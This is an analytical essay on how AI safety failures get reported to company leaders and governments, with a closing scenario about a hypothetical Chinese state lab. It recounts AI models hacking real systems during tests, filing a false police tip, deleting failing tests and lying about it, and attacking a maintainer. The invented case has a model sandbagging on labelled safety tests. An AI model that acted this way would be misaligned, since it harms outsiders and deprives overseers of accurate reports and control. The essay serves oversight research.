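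Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that after 72 days Anthropic found, in its own logs, a false tip that Claude had submitted about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. Anthropic notified the police the following week, two days before it published a report, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

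Most of the delay in the Medicare and Philadelphia cases came before anyone at the company knew there was anything to report. Fear can't explain that part of the delay, and a state laboratory that kept logs without reading them would have the same problem. The weeks OpenAI took to contact Australia are more worrying, because its security team already knew. The company may have been checking its facts or working through a long list of incidents, but the documents do not show which.

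None of these timelines shows when the companies' chief executives found out. They are good evidence of how news reaches outsiders, but weaker evidence of how it gets from an engineer to the top of a company. The decision to let the Hugging Face evaluation continue is one of the few pieces of evidence about this internal reporting.

### A figure just below two

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 understated how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This failure differed from the three incidents because the company had noticed the speedup and was choosing how to describe it.

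*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public report with a private version. In public, Anthropic described a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version and calculated that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

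Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven progress at twice the earlier pace. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's sentence was not false, since it matched the company's best estimate. But it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain the company was, so readers were less concerned than they would have been after reading the private version. A ministry's summary to a national leader could soften a warning in the same way. In Anthropic's case, an outsider was able to compare the two versions and publish the result.

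The company also had some control over that result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of a less thorough review in October, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic made no redactions to that review, but a company that used such a veto might leave no trace of the criticism.

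Anthropic also discloses things it is not required to. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* draws on the same August report, in which the company admitted to an eleven-month gap in a safeguard. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company for voluntarily revealing alarming facts, on the assumption that it is not leaving out the worst ones.

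### What pushes information out

Outsiders affected by an AI failure often don't notice it, though they are the most obvious source of disclosure. PBS reports that Anthropic models broke into three other organizations during security tests, and that two of them said they had not detected it. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. The Australian agency and the Philadelphia police also heard from the company responsible. Hugging Face is the only one of these six organizations known to have detected the intrusion itself.

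One disclosure often leads to others. In the weeks after OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had hacked real systems during testing. When a company expects its rivals to disclose their failures, it risks less by disclosing its own, and it has more to lose if someone later finds that it checked its logs and kept quiet. OpenAI's admission may also have prompted the search that uncovered the Medicare breach, which the company recorded three weeks later.

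Evaluators can help labs find failures just by asking for records. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic discovered an incident from January 2026. Evaluators can also help by challenging a lab's evidence, even when they accept its conclusion. In a review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but called the evidence for that conclusion inadequate.

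A company that wants to sell shares to the public has to describe its risks to investors, who can sue if the description is misleading. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes a filing from early November in which Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-driven progress. METR published its assessment on November 5. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. METR's assessment may have influenced the change, though the timing alone can't establish that.

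Officials, legislators and journalists can also demand or obtain documents. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and attorneys general in other states asked it to preserve its records. An employee who deletes embarrassing files after a subpoena risks prison, which makes it harder to avoid exposure that way. In Australia, ABC News obtained OpenAI's email, and almost 100 pages of messages became public because a senator from outside the governing party asked for them.

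### Departing staff and OpenAI's agreements

Former employees know what happened inside a company and no longer depend on it for promotion. For years, OpenAI made it expensive for them to criticize the company. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left over safety concerns, declined to sign and expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth.

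A clause like this gives someone in the dam inspector's position another reason not to report bad news. It also applied after employees had left, when they would otherwise have been freest to speak.

Within about a week of the story, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's earned shares and released most former employees from the agreements. The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called on AI companies to allow criticism and set up anonymous ways to report risks. The correction came fairly quickly once the story was public, but the agreements had also forbidden signatories to reveal that the agreements existed, which helps to explain why the story took so long to come out.

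### Legal duties and protections

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American state law written specifically for frontier AI companies. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

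Most incidents the law covers involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. But developers must also report a model that deceives them to undermine their controls or monitoring, even if no harm results, when the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. China's incident measures set much shorter deadlines but include no equivalent category.

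The model that deleted failing tests and lied about it would probably not qualify, because it is hard to connect a few missing tests to a catastrophe. If it had hidden that it was disabling its own monitoring, the case for a report would be much stronger. The developer is the first to judge whether an incident qualifies, and outsiders can't easily check that judgement because reports to the state are exempt from public records requests.

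SB 53 also prohibits retaliation against certain employees who warn the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and share its contents with their directors and officers at least once a quarter. This channel resembles the bypass a ruler would want, because it carries warnings past the team lead and the laboratory head.

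But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A software engineer who noticed the missing tests by chance might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects people who report suspected violations of the law, so it may not cover a warning about a dangerous model whose developer has broken no law.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine these developers a year later. A serious incident has to involve harm, such as a death or major disruption to critical infrastructure, so a near miss doesn't count. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, including five days to report a serious security breach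 such as a model copying itself out of the developer's control.

European protection for whistleblowers is broader. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, and lets them report directly to the authorities. In some circumstances, such as when the authorities fail to act, they can also go public. Whistleblowers who had reasonable grounds to believe their reports stay protected even if the reports turn out to be wrong.

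Rules like these reduce the penalty for a false alarm, which is a major concern for the dam inspector. They do less about the ordinary social consequences that Milliken and colleagues found, because a law that stops a company from firing an engineer can't keep the engineer's colleagues friendly.

### How far the public cases can be trusted

Publicly known incidents are not a random sample of failures. Suppose a lab has 100 failures in a year, of which ten affect outsiders. If the public hears of eight of those ten and nine of the other 90, almost half of the known cases will involve outsiders, although only a tenth of all failures did. Cases in which a model lies to its developer without affecting outsiders would be badly underrepresented. Known reporting delays are also misleading because they exclude failures that companies are still hiding.

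Incident counts are a poor way to compare countries. American companies have announced more break-ins by their models than Chinese companies have. This may be because they are more open, but they may also have more capable models, run riskier tests or search their logs more thoroughly. SemiAnalysis's finding that Chinese developers rarely publish safety results supports the first explanation, though Chinese researchers also disclose failures, as in the published account of ROME, an agent that mined cryptocurrency.

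### Regime type and secrecy

Private labs in democracies differ from a secret Chinese program in at least two ways, and only one of them is democracy. A classified program in the United States would lose many of the same sources of disclosure. The table below is inference, since neither kind of program is publicly known to exist for frontier AI:

| Source of disclosure | Private lab in a democracy | Classified program in a democracy | Secret state program in China |
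|---|---|---|---|
| Affected outsiders | Can complain publicly | Can complain, but may never learn whose model it was | The same for foreigners, while censors can silence people in China |
| Journalists | Can investigate and publish | Can publish leaks, but their sources risk prison | Only foreign media could publish, and their sources risk prison |
| Independent evaluators | As much access as the company allows | Only people with security clearance | Only people the state approves |
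| Securities filings | Required if the company sells shares to the public | None | None |
| Courts and legislators | Can demand documents | Can demand some, usually in private | The party controls both |
| Competitors | Several | Few, if the government merges the labs | Few, if the government merges the labs |
| Departing staff | Can speak, within the limits of their contracts | Can criticize but not reveal secrets | Can do neither safely |

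Secrecy would remove securities filings, most outside evaluation, and much of what journalists and former staff could contribute. It would also weaken the law, because the EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Merging the labs would remove competitors, and a democracy or a dictatorship could do this openly or in secret. An engineer in a merged program would also have nowhere else to do the same work, so offending a superior would be riskier than in an industry with several employers.

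Democracies have kept dangerous failures and experiments secret for decades. In December 1949, staff at Hanford, an American plutonium plant in Washington State, deliberately released radioactive iodine over the surrounding area as part of a military experiment. The public learned of it only in 1986, when residents and journalists pressed the government for documents. Senior officials had known about the experiment at the time, so the secrecy was not evidence of a failure of upward reporting.

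Regime type most affects who can act against the people in charge. Even in a classified American program, an engineer could lawfully take a concern to an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee, neither of which answers to the head of the program. The engineer might still lose a security clearance and a career. In China, the bodies that could investigate a laboratory head ultimately answer to the same party that manages everyone's careers, and there are no opposition legislators who could request the laboratory's emails.

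## Proposed warning channels for a government AI project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines that the US government has merged frontier AI development into a single project under its control. Technical staff would usually be the first to see dangerous behavior, so much of the proposal concerns how their warnings would reach the project's leaders and the president. The proposal draws on interviews with experts and on practice in other fields, and no AI project has tested it as a whole.

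### Reports that fall due

Technical teams would have to report on three occasions:

- at regular intervals, such as every quarter
- whenever the project's effective compute (a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more processing power) had grown by a set factor
- whenever a model showed a capability that the project had listed in advance

In 2025, OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests each time effective compute doubled. Anthropic's threshold was a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's was sixfold. If a project increased its effective compute a hundredfold, OpenAI's rule would trigger six rounds of tests, Anthropic's three and Google DeepMind's two.

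A scheduled report makes honesty less conspicuous. A dam inspector who notes seepage on a quarterly form is doing routine paperwork, whereas volunteering a memo about it would look like making trouble. Scheduled reporting therefore lowers k, the penalty for bringing bad news. It also makes concealment riskier, because the inspector has to enter something false or leave a suspicious blank.

Hastings-Woodhouse would set the thresholds for reporting well below those for halting work. This should help, since a laboratory head has less reason to suppress a report that doesn't stop the project. The reports would go to the leadership, an internal audit team and a risk-monitoring team, so no single recipient could suppress one.

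The risk-monitoring team would estimate the danger at each stage, such as before the project trained a model or began using it internally, and other people would decide what to do about it. A separate team would have less reason to lower the estimate than someone who wants to train the next model. The team would also raise h, the chance that someone discovers what an engineer kept quiet about, but it would still depend on the engineers for much of its data.

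### An emergency line

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a channel for sudden dangers modeled on CRITIC, an American system for sending urgent intelligence to the president. The National Security Agency's *Did Anyone Tell the President?* describes the failures that led to CRITIC. In October 1956, the day after Israel attacked Egypt, the agency issued an alert that took seven hours to leave the building. A year later, President Eisenhower learned of the Sputnik launch 24 hours after it happened.

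Before the CRITIC system started in July 1958, a message of this kind took an average of nine and a half hours to get from the person reporting it to intelligence officers in Washington, according to Tidwell's *Notes on the Critic System*, a declassified CIA article. The average soon fell to about an hour and a half, and by the end of the first year it was an hour or less.

Better equipment explains part of the improvement, but the rules had changed too. Washington gave field staff a list of categories and told them to label any message that fit one. Labeled messages went to all the main intelligence agencies at once, and officials there judged their importance before passing them to the White House. Some turned out to be minor, which Tidwell accepts because field staff could not see the whole pattern. Such tolerance lowers c, the penalty for a false alarm.

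CRITIC is good evidence that a government can make urgent messages travel faster, but it provides little evidence about whether people will send them when they fear the consequences. An American who reported Soviet military activity was not accusing a superior of anything. A similar line in an AI project would help only if the first person to notice a problem chose to use it, as with China's direct reporting system for hospitals.

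### Dissent and the power to stop work

For the many concerns that are not emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a channel like the one at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel reviews an employee's technical objection. Its members should ideally come from outside the employee's chain of command, and the employee can appeal. The channel would have to resolve the disagreement, whereas some government dissent channels only inform leaders that somebody disagrees. Requiring a resolution would give people who think speaking up is pointless a reason to try it.

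The employee could stay anonymous by having a surrogate argue the case. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests this because fear of retaliation has often kept people from using existing channels, and retaliation has sometimes occurred even where agencies formally ban it.

The boldest proposal would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run. The engineer would ask a designated colleague, who would stop the run without anyone else's approval. The engineer might then have an hour to justify the pause to the audit and risk-monitoring teams, and a longer pause would need more senior approval. Toyota's factory workers have a similar power to stop the production line.

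A saboteur could abuse the power to pause training, but short pauses waste little time. If 500 people each caused one needless hour-long pause every two years, the project would lose 250 hours a year, or about 3% of its training time.

### What nine industries show

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, dams, rail and healthcare. They describe a reporting system by seven choices:

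1. whether its goal is to learn from failures or to hold someone responsible
2. who sends reports and who receives them
3. whether it covers safety, security or people's rights
4. how far a danger must have developed, from a mere hazard to actual harm
5. whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
6. who can find out the reporter's name
7. what the recipient does next

Whether a reporting system is meant for learning or accountability affects most of the other choices in its design. Few systems manage both, because people are reluctant to volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. Wei and Heim suggest running a separate system for each goal. China's cybersecurity rules combine the two by requiring an operator's final report on an incident to cover who was liable.

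Most of the incidents a project can learn from are near misses. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events, and a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents hurt nobody. A reporting system that covered only harmful events would miss nearly all of this evidence.

Loopholes in reporting rules also matter. Some American states did not require companies to report a data breach if the stolen data was encrypted, and companies kept quiet even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13%.

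All nine case studies come from the United States, so they can't show how well the same designs work where courts and legislators offer less protection.

### How aviation collects near misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots and air traffic control had misunderstood each other. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain (NASA, 2021). The crew told United, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

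The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded with a program for reporting near misses. According to General Aviation News (2012), the program received no reports. Pilots would have been confessing to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In August 1975 the FAA agreed to let NASA receive the reports instead, since NASA has no power over pilots or airlines. According to Wei and Heim, NASA has received over two million reports since then.

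The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the procedure. Anyone, including pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers, can send NASA a report with their name on a separate strip. NASA staff contact the reporter if they need to know more, then stamp the strip with the date and return it without keeping a copy. They also remove other identifying details from the report. They pass urgent hazards to the FAA promptly and publish findings regularly.

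Reporters get two kinds of protection. The FAA can't use the report to punish them. If it learns of a violation in some other way, a reporter can use the strip as proof of having reported and avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA may still record the violation. This second protection has four conditions:

- The violation was not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
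- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

If a report describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the authorities with the name attached.

The strip works like insurance for pilots, who benefit from it even if the hazard turns out to be trivial. The dam inspector, by contrast, received the reward, b, only if the danger proved real. The deadline also encourages pilots to report quickly.

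However, the FAA's promise covers only its own penalties, and an AI engineer probably has more to fear from the laboratory head than from a regulator. Excluding deliberate violations could also be a problem. An engineer who knowingly switched off a monitor to meet a deadline, and then saw the model misbehave, would get no immunity for reporting it.

The model has also been hard to copy. American railroads have a similar program, which NASA also runs, but only 23 of 800 companies took part, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim expect that AI companies might be reluctant to join such a program too. A government could at least order its own project to join.

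### Ten incidents and eight criteria

A warning that reaches the right office can still fail if the person who reads it doesn't take it seriously. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents call for an international response and applies them to ten incidents. A government could use similar criteria to decide what to tell its leader.

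The criteria ask, for example, whether AI caused the incident, how severe the harm was, and whether it could spread across borders. Gomez and colleagues escalated five incidents, issued a lower-level alert for two and discarded three. These four show how the criteria work:

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used an AI coding tool for espionage in several countries | Escalate |
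| An AI coding agent researched a software maintainer who had rejected its work, then publicly attacked him | Alert |
| A military reportedly used AI to choose targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities to violent conversations by a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

The coding agent was the test's example of loss of control, and it received only an alert. The OpenAI case was a failure to pass on a warning, but it did not count because AI had not caused the shooting. The military case fell under an exemption that many existing rules contain. Such an exemption could also hide a secret state AI program.

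Gomez and colleagues also found weaknesses in existing laws. Most require confirmed harm, but a developer may see a model behave dangerously and never learn whether harm resulted. The laws tend to apply their threshold to each incident separately, so many small harms with the same cause may never reach it. Some use legal tests that nobody could apply quickly. The laws are also written for distinct events, which makes slow, continuous harm hard to report.

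One proposed remedy is a short list of events that a developer must escalate immediately, even if no one has been hurt. The list includes loss of control, a model's help with weapons of mass destruction, and the escape or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Similarly, the World Health Organization's rules require countries to report even one case of smallpox.

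Unfamiliar dangers remain hard to handle. Gomez and colleagues considered making novelty a separate criterion but rejected the idea, partly because their criterion for near misses already covers some new failures. The model that deleted failing tests and lied about it would probably receive an alert at most, and only if the reader realized that other models might do the same.

The test shows where such criteria can fail, but it doesn't measure how often they do. The team both chose the ten incidents and wrote the criteria, and other assessors might have judged some cases differently.

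### Fixed triggers and anonymity under an autocrat

The rest of this section applies these designs to a state AI program in an autocracy. It is inference except where it describes existing Chinese laws and programs.

Fixed triggers would be the easiest design to adopt because they do not require anyone to trust the ruler. A rule requiring a report at a set level of computing power would be especially hard to evade, since a ruler can check a laboratory's chips and electricity use without asking its engineers. The rule would ensure that a report arrived, but the report could still be incomplete.

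A list of dangerous capabilities would work best for dangers that somebody had foreseen, and rehearsals have the same limitation. In *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?*, the political scientist Dali Yang (2026) describes a national exercise that China's health commission held in July 2019. The scenario was an acute infectious disease arriving from abroad, and participants practiced reporting information. Less than six months later, a new disease appeared inside the country and the reporting system failed.

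China has since tried to extend its reporting rules to unfamiliar diseases. Its revised infectious diseases law, in force since September 2025, requires medical institutions to report sudden outbreaks of unknown origin within two hours, according to *April 2025*, by the newsletter writer Changhao (2025). A state AI program could similarly require a report whenever staff still could not explain a model's behavior after, say, two days. Staff would still have to admit that they could not explain it, but a deadline would make it harder to delay the report by keeping an investigation open until after a product launch.

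Anonymity would protect AI engineers less than it protects pilots. Thousands of pilots might have had a particular kind of near miss, but perhaps only five people could have opened a particular log. A laboratory head who learned that one of them had filed a report could punish all five. Reporting through a surrogate would not help much, because the details of the complaint would identify the group, and removing them would make the warning less useful.

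The recipient could conceal who had made a report by also inspecting logs at random. If five in six of its inquiries came from random checks, the chance that a particular one of those five engineers had prompted a given inquiry would fall to about 3%. The random checks would also find some problems that nobody had reported. The recipient would need access to the logs and enough expertise to understand them.

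An employee who stopped a training run could not stay anonymous to the colleague running it, and an autocrat might fear sabotage too much to give employees that power. An autocrat would find it easier to accept software that automatically paused the run when it detected a listed danger.

### Who would receive the warnings

Aviation regulators generally favor an independent recipient for safety reports. Training material from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, recommends that someone other than the regulator run a confidential reporting program, because even the perception that reports might lead to punishment can discourage people from reporting.

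China has had such a program since 2004, and its contact address is at the Civil Aviation University of China, according to ICAO. Chinese airlines also collect reports themselves. Xiamen Airlines received 21,365 voluntary safety reports from staff in 2024 and made 7,879 corrections as a result, according to IATA's *Safety Leadership in Practice*. This suggests that employees in an autocracy will report problems when doing so is routine. However, the totals don't show how many reports embarrassed a senior manager, and problems such as a confusing maintenance manual don't threaten a national leader's reputation.

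A body that receives AI warnings would need more protection than a university office. If the ministry in charge of the program controlled the body's budget or its staff's future jobs, the body would have reason to be lenient. The companies running China's pollution monitors became lenient after cities gave them other work. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress create a board of technical experts with legal authority to block the training of a model. An autocrat could give a board the same legal authority, but could also dissolve it the first time it tried to block a model.

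A small technical office that reported directly to the leader would be more realistic. The leader would have an interest in protecting it from the ministry, because it would provide information that the ministry did not control. But most people with the necessary expertise might already work for the program and expect to return to it. The office could also exaggerate dangers to make itself more important.

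### Immunity from a ruler who can change his mind

The dam inspector's decision shows how much depends on whether people believe a promise of immunity. When exposure was as likely as not, the reasons to report came to 1.2 and the reasons to keep quiet to 1.9. The expected penalty for a false alarm made up 0.9 of the 1.9. If the inspector believes with probability r that a promise of immunity will hold, the reasons to keep quiet fall to

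1 + 0.9(1 − r).

The inspector therefore reports only if r is above about 78%. The remaining 1 is the inspector's loss from bringing bad news, which the promise does not change.

A ruler who offers immunity for reporting safety failures wants people to believe the offer before they report, but may want someone to blame afterwards. The FAA faces a similar temptation, but a federal regulation restricts its use of the reports, and NASA, which receives them, has by then returned the strips with the reporters' names to the reporters. An autocrat can change the regulation and order whoever receives the reports to hand over whatever they have, and the main restraint is that nobody would report again.

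This restraint works best for small matters. Punishing someone who reported a minor fault would gain the ruler almost nothing and discourage many future reports. If a report shows that the ruler's favorite project is dangerous, the ruler has much more reason to break the promise of immunity, so that promise is likely to be least credible for the warnings that matter most. Chinese officials also have the famous precedent of 1957, when Mao's party began purging "rightists" only months after inviting people to criticize it.

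China has nevertheless begun to promise immunity to people who report public health threats. DW reported that its 2020 biosecurity law protected health workers whose emergency warnings proved false. The revised infectious diseases law protects people who lawfully report a disease, even if the alarm is false, and introduces penalties for institutions that interfere with reporting. A law on health emergencies followed in September 2025 and contains a similar protection, according to Xinhua's *China adopts new law to enhance public health emergency response capacity* (2025). In February 2026 the state also announced a plan to pay the first people to report signs of a major outbreak.

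Together these measures lower the penalty for a false alarm, reward correct warnings and give superiors a reason not to obstruct reports. China's AI rules contain no such combination, but legislators could copy much of the wording. No outbreak like the one in Wuhan has yet tested whether the promises hold. Dali Yang thinks the reforms have strengthened the system but that politics still constrains it.

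An autocrat could therefore credibly adopt scheduled reports, reporting triggers based on computing power, random checks of logs and an emergency line to a technical office, because these provide more information without requiring restraint later. The autocrat could also offer immunity for honest false alarms, particularly if he or she publicly rewards someone whose warning turned out to be wrong. A board that can overrule the leader is not credible, and neither is a guarantee that nobody will suffer for reporting a failure that humiliates the leader. Even the FAA's promise rests partly on a long record, which a new state AI program would lack. The FAA reported in 2021 that NASA had never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

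## Would engineers in a state AI program raise the alarm?

An engineer in a state AI program would probably tell someone nearby about a model that seemed to be deceiving its testers. The country's leader would be much less likely to hear about it in a form that sounded dangerous. Much of this is inference, more so at some steps of the reporting chain than at others.

Suppose a Chinese state laboratory is a few weeks from finishing a new model. An engineer wants to know how well it can break into computer systems. She gives it 40 hacking tasks with a label that identifies them as a safety test, and 40 similar tasks that look like ordinary work. The model solves 11 of the first set and 19 of the second. It may have recognized the test and hidden its ability, in which case the laboratory can't rely on its other safety results either. Or the second set may have been a little easier. (The case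 is made up.)

### The engineer

The engineer has the full transcripts, and nobody above her is likely to see as much. But her evidence is weak. If the model treated both sets alike, chance would produce a gap this large 6% to 11% of the time, depending on which standard statistical test she uses. Researchers usually want a figure below 5%. Running 400 tasks of each kind would probably settle the question, but would take processor time her colleagues want for finishing the model.

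Employees of at least one Chinese laboratory may have fought over computing power. In 2025 someone who claimed to work on Huawei's Pangu models published an anonymous account of the project. AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Inside AI 16* summarizes one complaint as a "frustrating double standard" in access to computing power. The account appeared during a dispute over whether Huawei had copied a model from Alibaba, which Huawei denied, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Nobody has confirmed the writer's claims.

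The engineer has little to gain from a formal report, since China's incident rules offer no reward for reporting a failure that harmed nobody. In an open laboratory she could publish the result instead, as Chinese teams have done with findings about models that copy themselves or falsify logs. A secret program would prevent her from reaching outside readers.

She also risks little by mentioning the result to her team lead over lunch, so she probably will. This is an inference, and research on ordinary companies is some evidence against it, because employees there often keep quiet until they have solid data.

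Skilled engineers can also find other jobs. A county official's whole career lies inside the party, but an engineer with several job offers has less to fear from an angry boss. We can only guess how much bolder this would make her. The advantage would shrink if the state merged the laboratories or stopped people who knew its secrets from changing employers. Resigning wouldn't in itself warn anyone, and if she left quietly, the laboratory would lose the person most likely to repeat the test.

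The Pangu writer did warn the public, and the internet made that easy. But the anonymous posts were about copying and research management, according to Digitimes. Someone who published a secret state model's test results would take a far greater risk, and security officers would have few suspects to investigate.

### The team lead

The team lead has two numbers from an engineer whose judgment he may not trust. If the model later causes harm, investigators could find the transcripts, so passing the result on would protect him. But it would also mean taking a statistically weak result to a busy laboratory head just before a deadline.

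Logs are less of a safeguard here than they would be if the model had broken into something. Each transcript shows only that the model solved a task or failed it. The suspicious pattern appears when someone compares the solved tasks with the failed ones, so software that looks for forbidden actions would find nothing. Even when OpenAI's agent did something plainly wrong by breaking into the Australian Medicare portal, OpenAI took weeks to find the break-in in its own records.

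If the team lead expects an investigation, he may also report the problem vaguely. He could describe it as a "possible difference in difficulty between test sets" and recommend another look after the launch. That would be accurate and would protect him later, but no one would delay a model because of it. The 1984 letter about Chernobyl's control rods was similarly mild. Logs would therefore probably make complete silence rarer and vague reports more common, though this too is inference.

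### The laboratory head

The laboratory head reads the team lead's sentence in a summary of work by many teams. Suppose he has promised the ministry that the new model will match the best American one by the end of the year. Drawing attention to the sentence would gain him almost nothing and could make him miss the deadline.

The evidence for silence is strongest at this step. Chinese officials have misreported growth, harvests and accident deaths when their careers depended on the numbers. Applying this to the head of a laboratory is an inference, but it assumes only that his next post depends on the model's success. A famous scientist might care less about promotion and more about what other scientists think. That could lead him to report a deceptive model or to hide it, since the model would embarrass him in front of them too.

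He would also have to explain why his laboratory had trained a model to deceive people. He could most easily avoid the question by solving the problem before reporting it. The developers of ROME, the agent that mined cryptocurrency, had a fix to describe when they published.

A fix for deception is harder to check. The laboratory could train the model until its two scores matched, but they would match at about 19 if the model stopped hiding its ability and at about 11 if it learned to recognize the disguised tests and held back on those too. The second result would look better to the ministry, because the model would seem to have become worse at hacking.

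### What the ministry means by safety

By the time news of a safety failure reaches the ministry, it may be one line in the safety section of a monthly report. The line above it might give the model's pass rate on safety tests as 98%. To interpret that figure, an official would need to know what the tests measured.

Chinese safety tests often measure what a model is willing to say. Sheehan and Singer find that control over politically sensitive content has mainly driven the country's binding AI rules. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, compared Chinese safety tests with foreign ones. According to AI Safety in China, it found that the Chinese tests focus more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values, while the foreign tests focus more on frontier risks and malicious intentions.

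A model that refuses every forbidden question and conceals its hacking ability could do very well on content tests. The ministry's official would then have a genuine safety score that was unrelated to the engineer's finding. A laboratory with few safety staff would also have good reason to assign them to content testing, because a model that insults the leadership would cause trouble as soon as it was released.

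The official could cite the same CAICT report to justify setting the finding aside. The report ranks risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity, and it rates loss of control from general AI as "medium-low priority" because the harm would be very great but seemed unlikely in the near term. Data leaks by chatbots in some industries rank higher, as medium priority. CAICT also recommended long-term monitoring of loss of control, and its ranking was a reasonable way to divide limited attention in 2025. But an official who applied the ranking to the engineer's case would be dismissing evidence that such behavior may have happened on the grounds that it was unlikely.

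The official meaning of safety has since widened. In May 2026 the internet regulator and other bodies issued guidelines that require developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the security risks. China is also drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Unlike the older rules, these give an official a category for the engineer's finding.

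The official might still be unable to judge the warning. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both China and the United States, in which the people with power aren't the ones who know how to test models. It concludes that Beijing still has no frontier-risk evaluator with clear authority. So the official could ask the laboratory for a second opinion, but the laboratory head would then be reviewing his own model. The official could instead pass the matter to another ministry, but would then lose control of a project that the two of them had promised to deliver.

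The Chinese rules and tests are evidence of what officials pay attention to, but we can only infer how an official would treat one ambiguous line in a secret report.

### Advisers, scientists and shortcuts

The leader's advisers see a summary of the ministry's summary. They gain if they spot a danger that the ministry missed, but they lose if they take up the leader's time with what turns out to be the result of a badly designed test. Few of them could tell a real danger from a flawed test result.

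Elite scientists might help engineers raise the alarm. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutions that represents China abroad and advises the government. Its members include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (computing's most prestigious prize); Xue Lan, an outside adviser to the State Council; and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. A researcher who trusted one of them could, in principle, get a warning past the laboratory head and the ministry in a single conversation.

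Even with access to leaders, the scientist would first have to hear about the finding, and in a secret program the engineer could commit an offense by describing it. Carnegie also found the association's exact relationship with the government unclear.

Scientists have had more success with general warnings. In November 2025, an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organizes, proposed that countries prepare to suspend risky experiments and halt the use of dangerous models. At the time, AI Safety in China observed that the official accounts of the main sessions barely mentioned AI, and concluded that experts rather than top leaders were driving the discussion. Within a year, Xi was speaking at home and abroad about human control of AI. The concern has evidently reached the top leaders, whoever raised it, but scientists can warn about AI in general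 without accusing any particular laboratory.

The chain may also be shorter than six people. If the leader met the laboratory head every month, a warning would need three hand-offs instead of five. With an 80% chance of success at each hand-off, it would reach the leader 51% of the time instead of 33%. The shorter chain removes the ministry and the advisers but keeps the laboratory head, who has the most to lose. If the laboratory head passed on only one such warning in five, the short chain would deliver 13% of warnings and the long chain 8%, though the long chain would include people who could ask the laboratory awkward questions. It is unknown how much contact the head of a real program would have with the leader.

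### Xi's concern and its two effects

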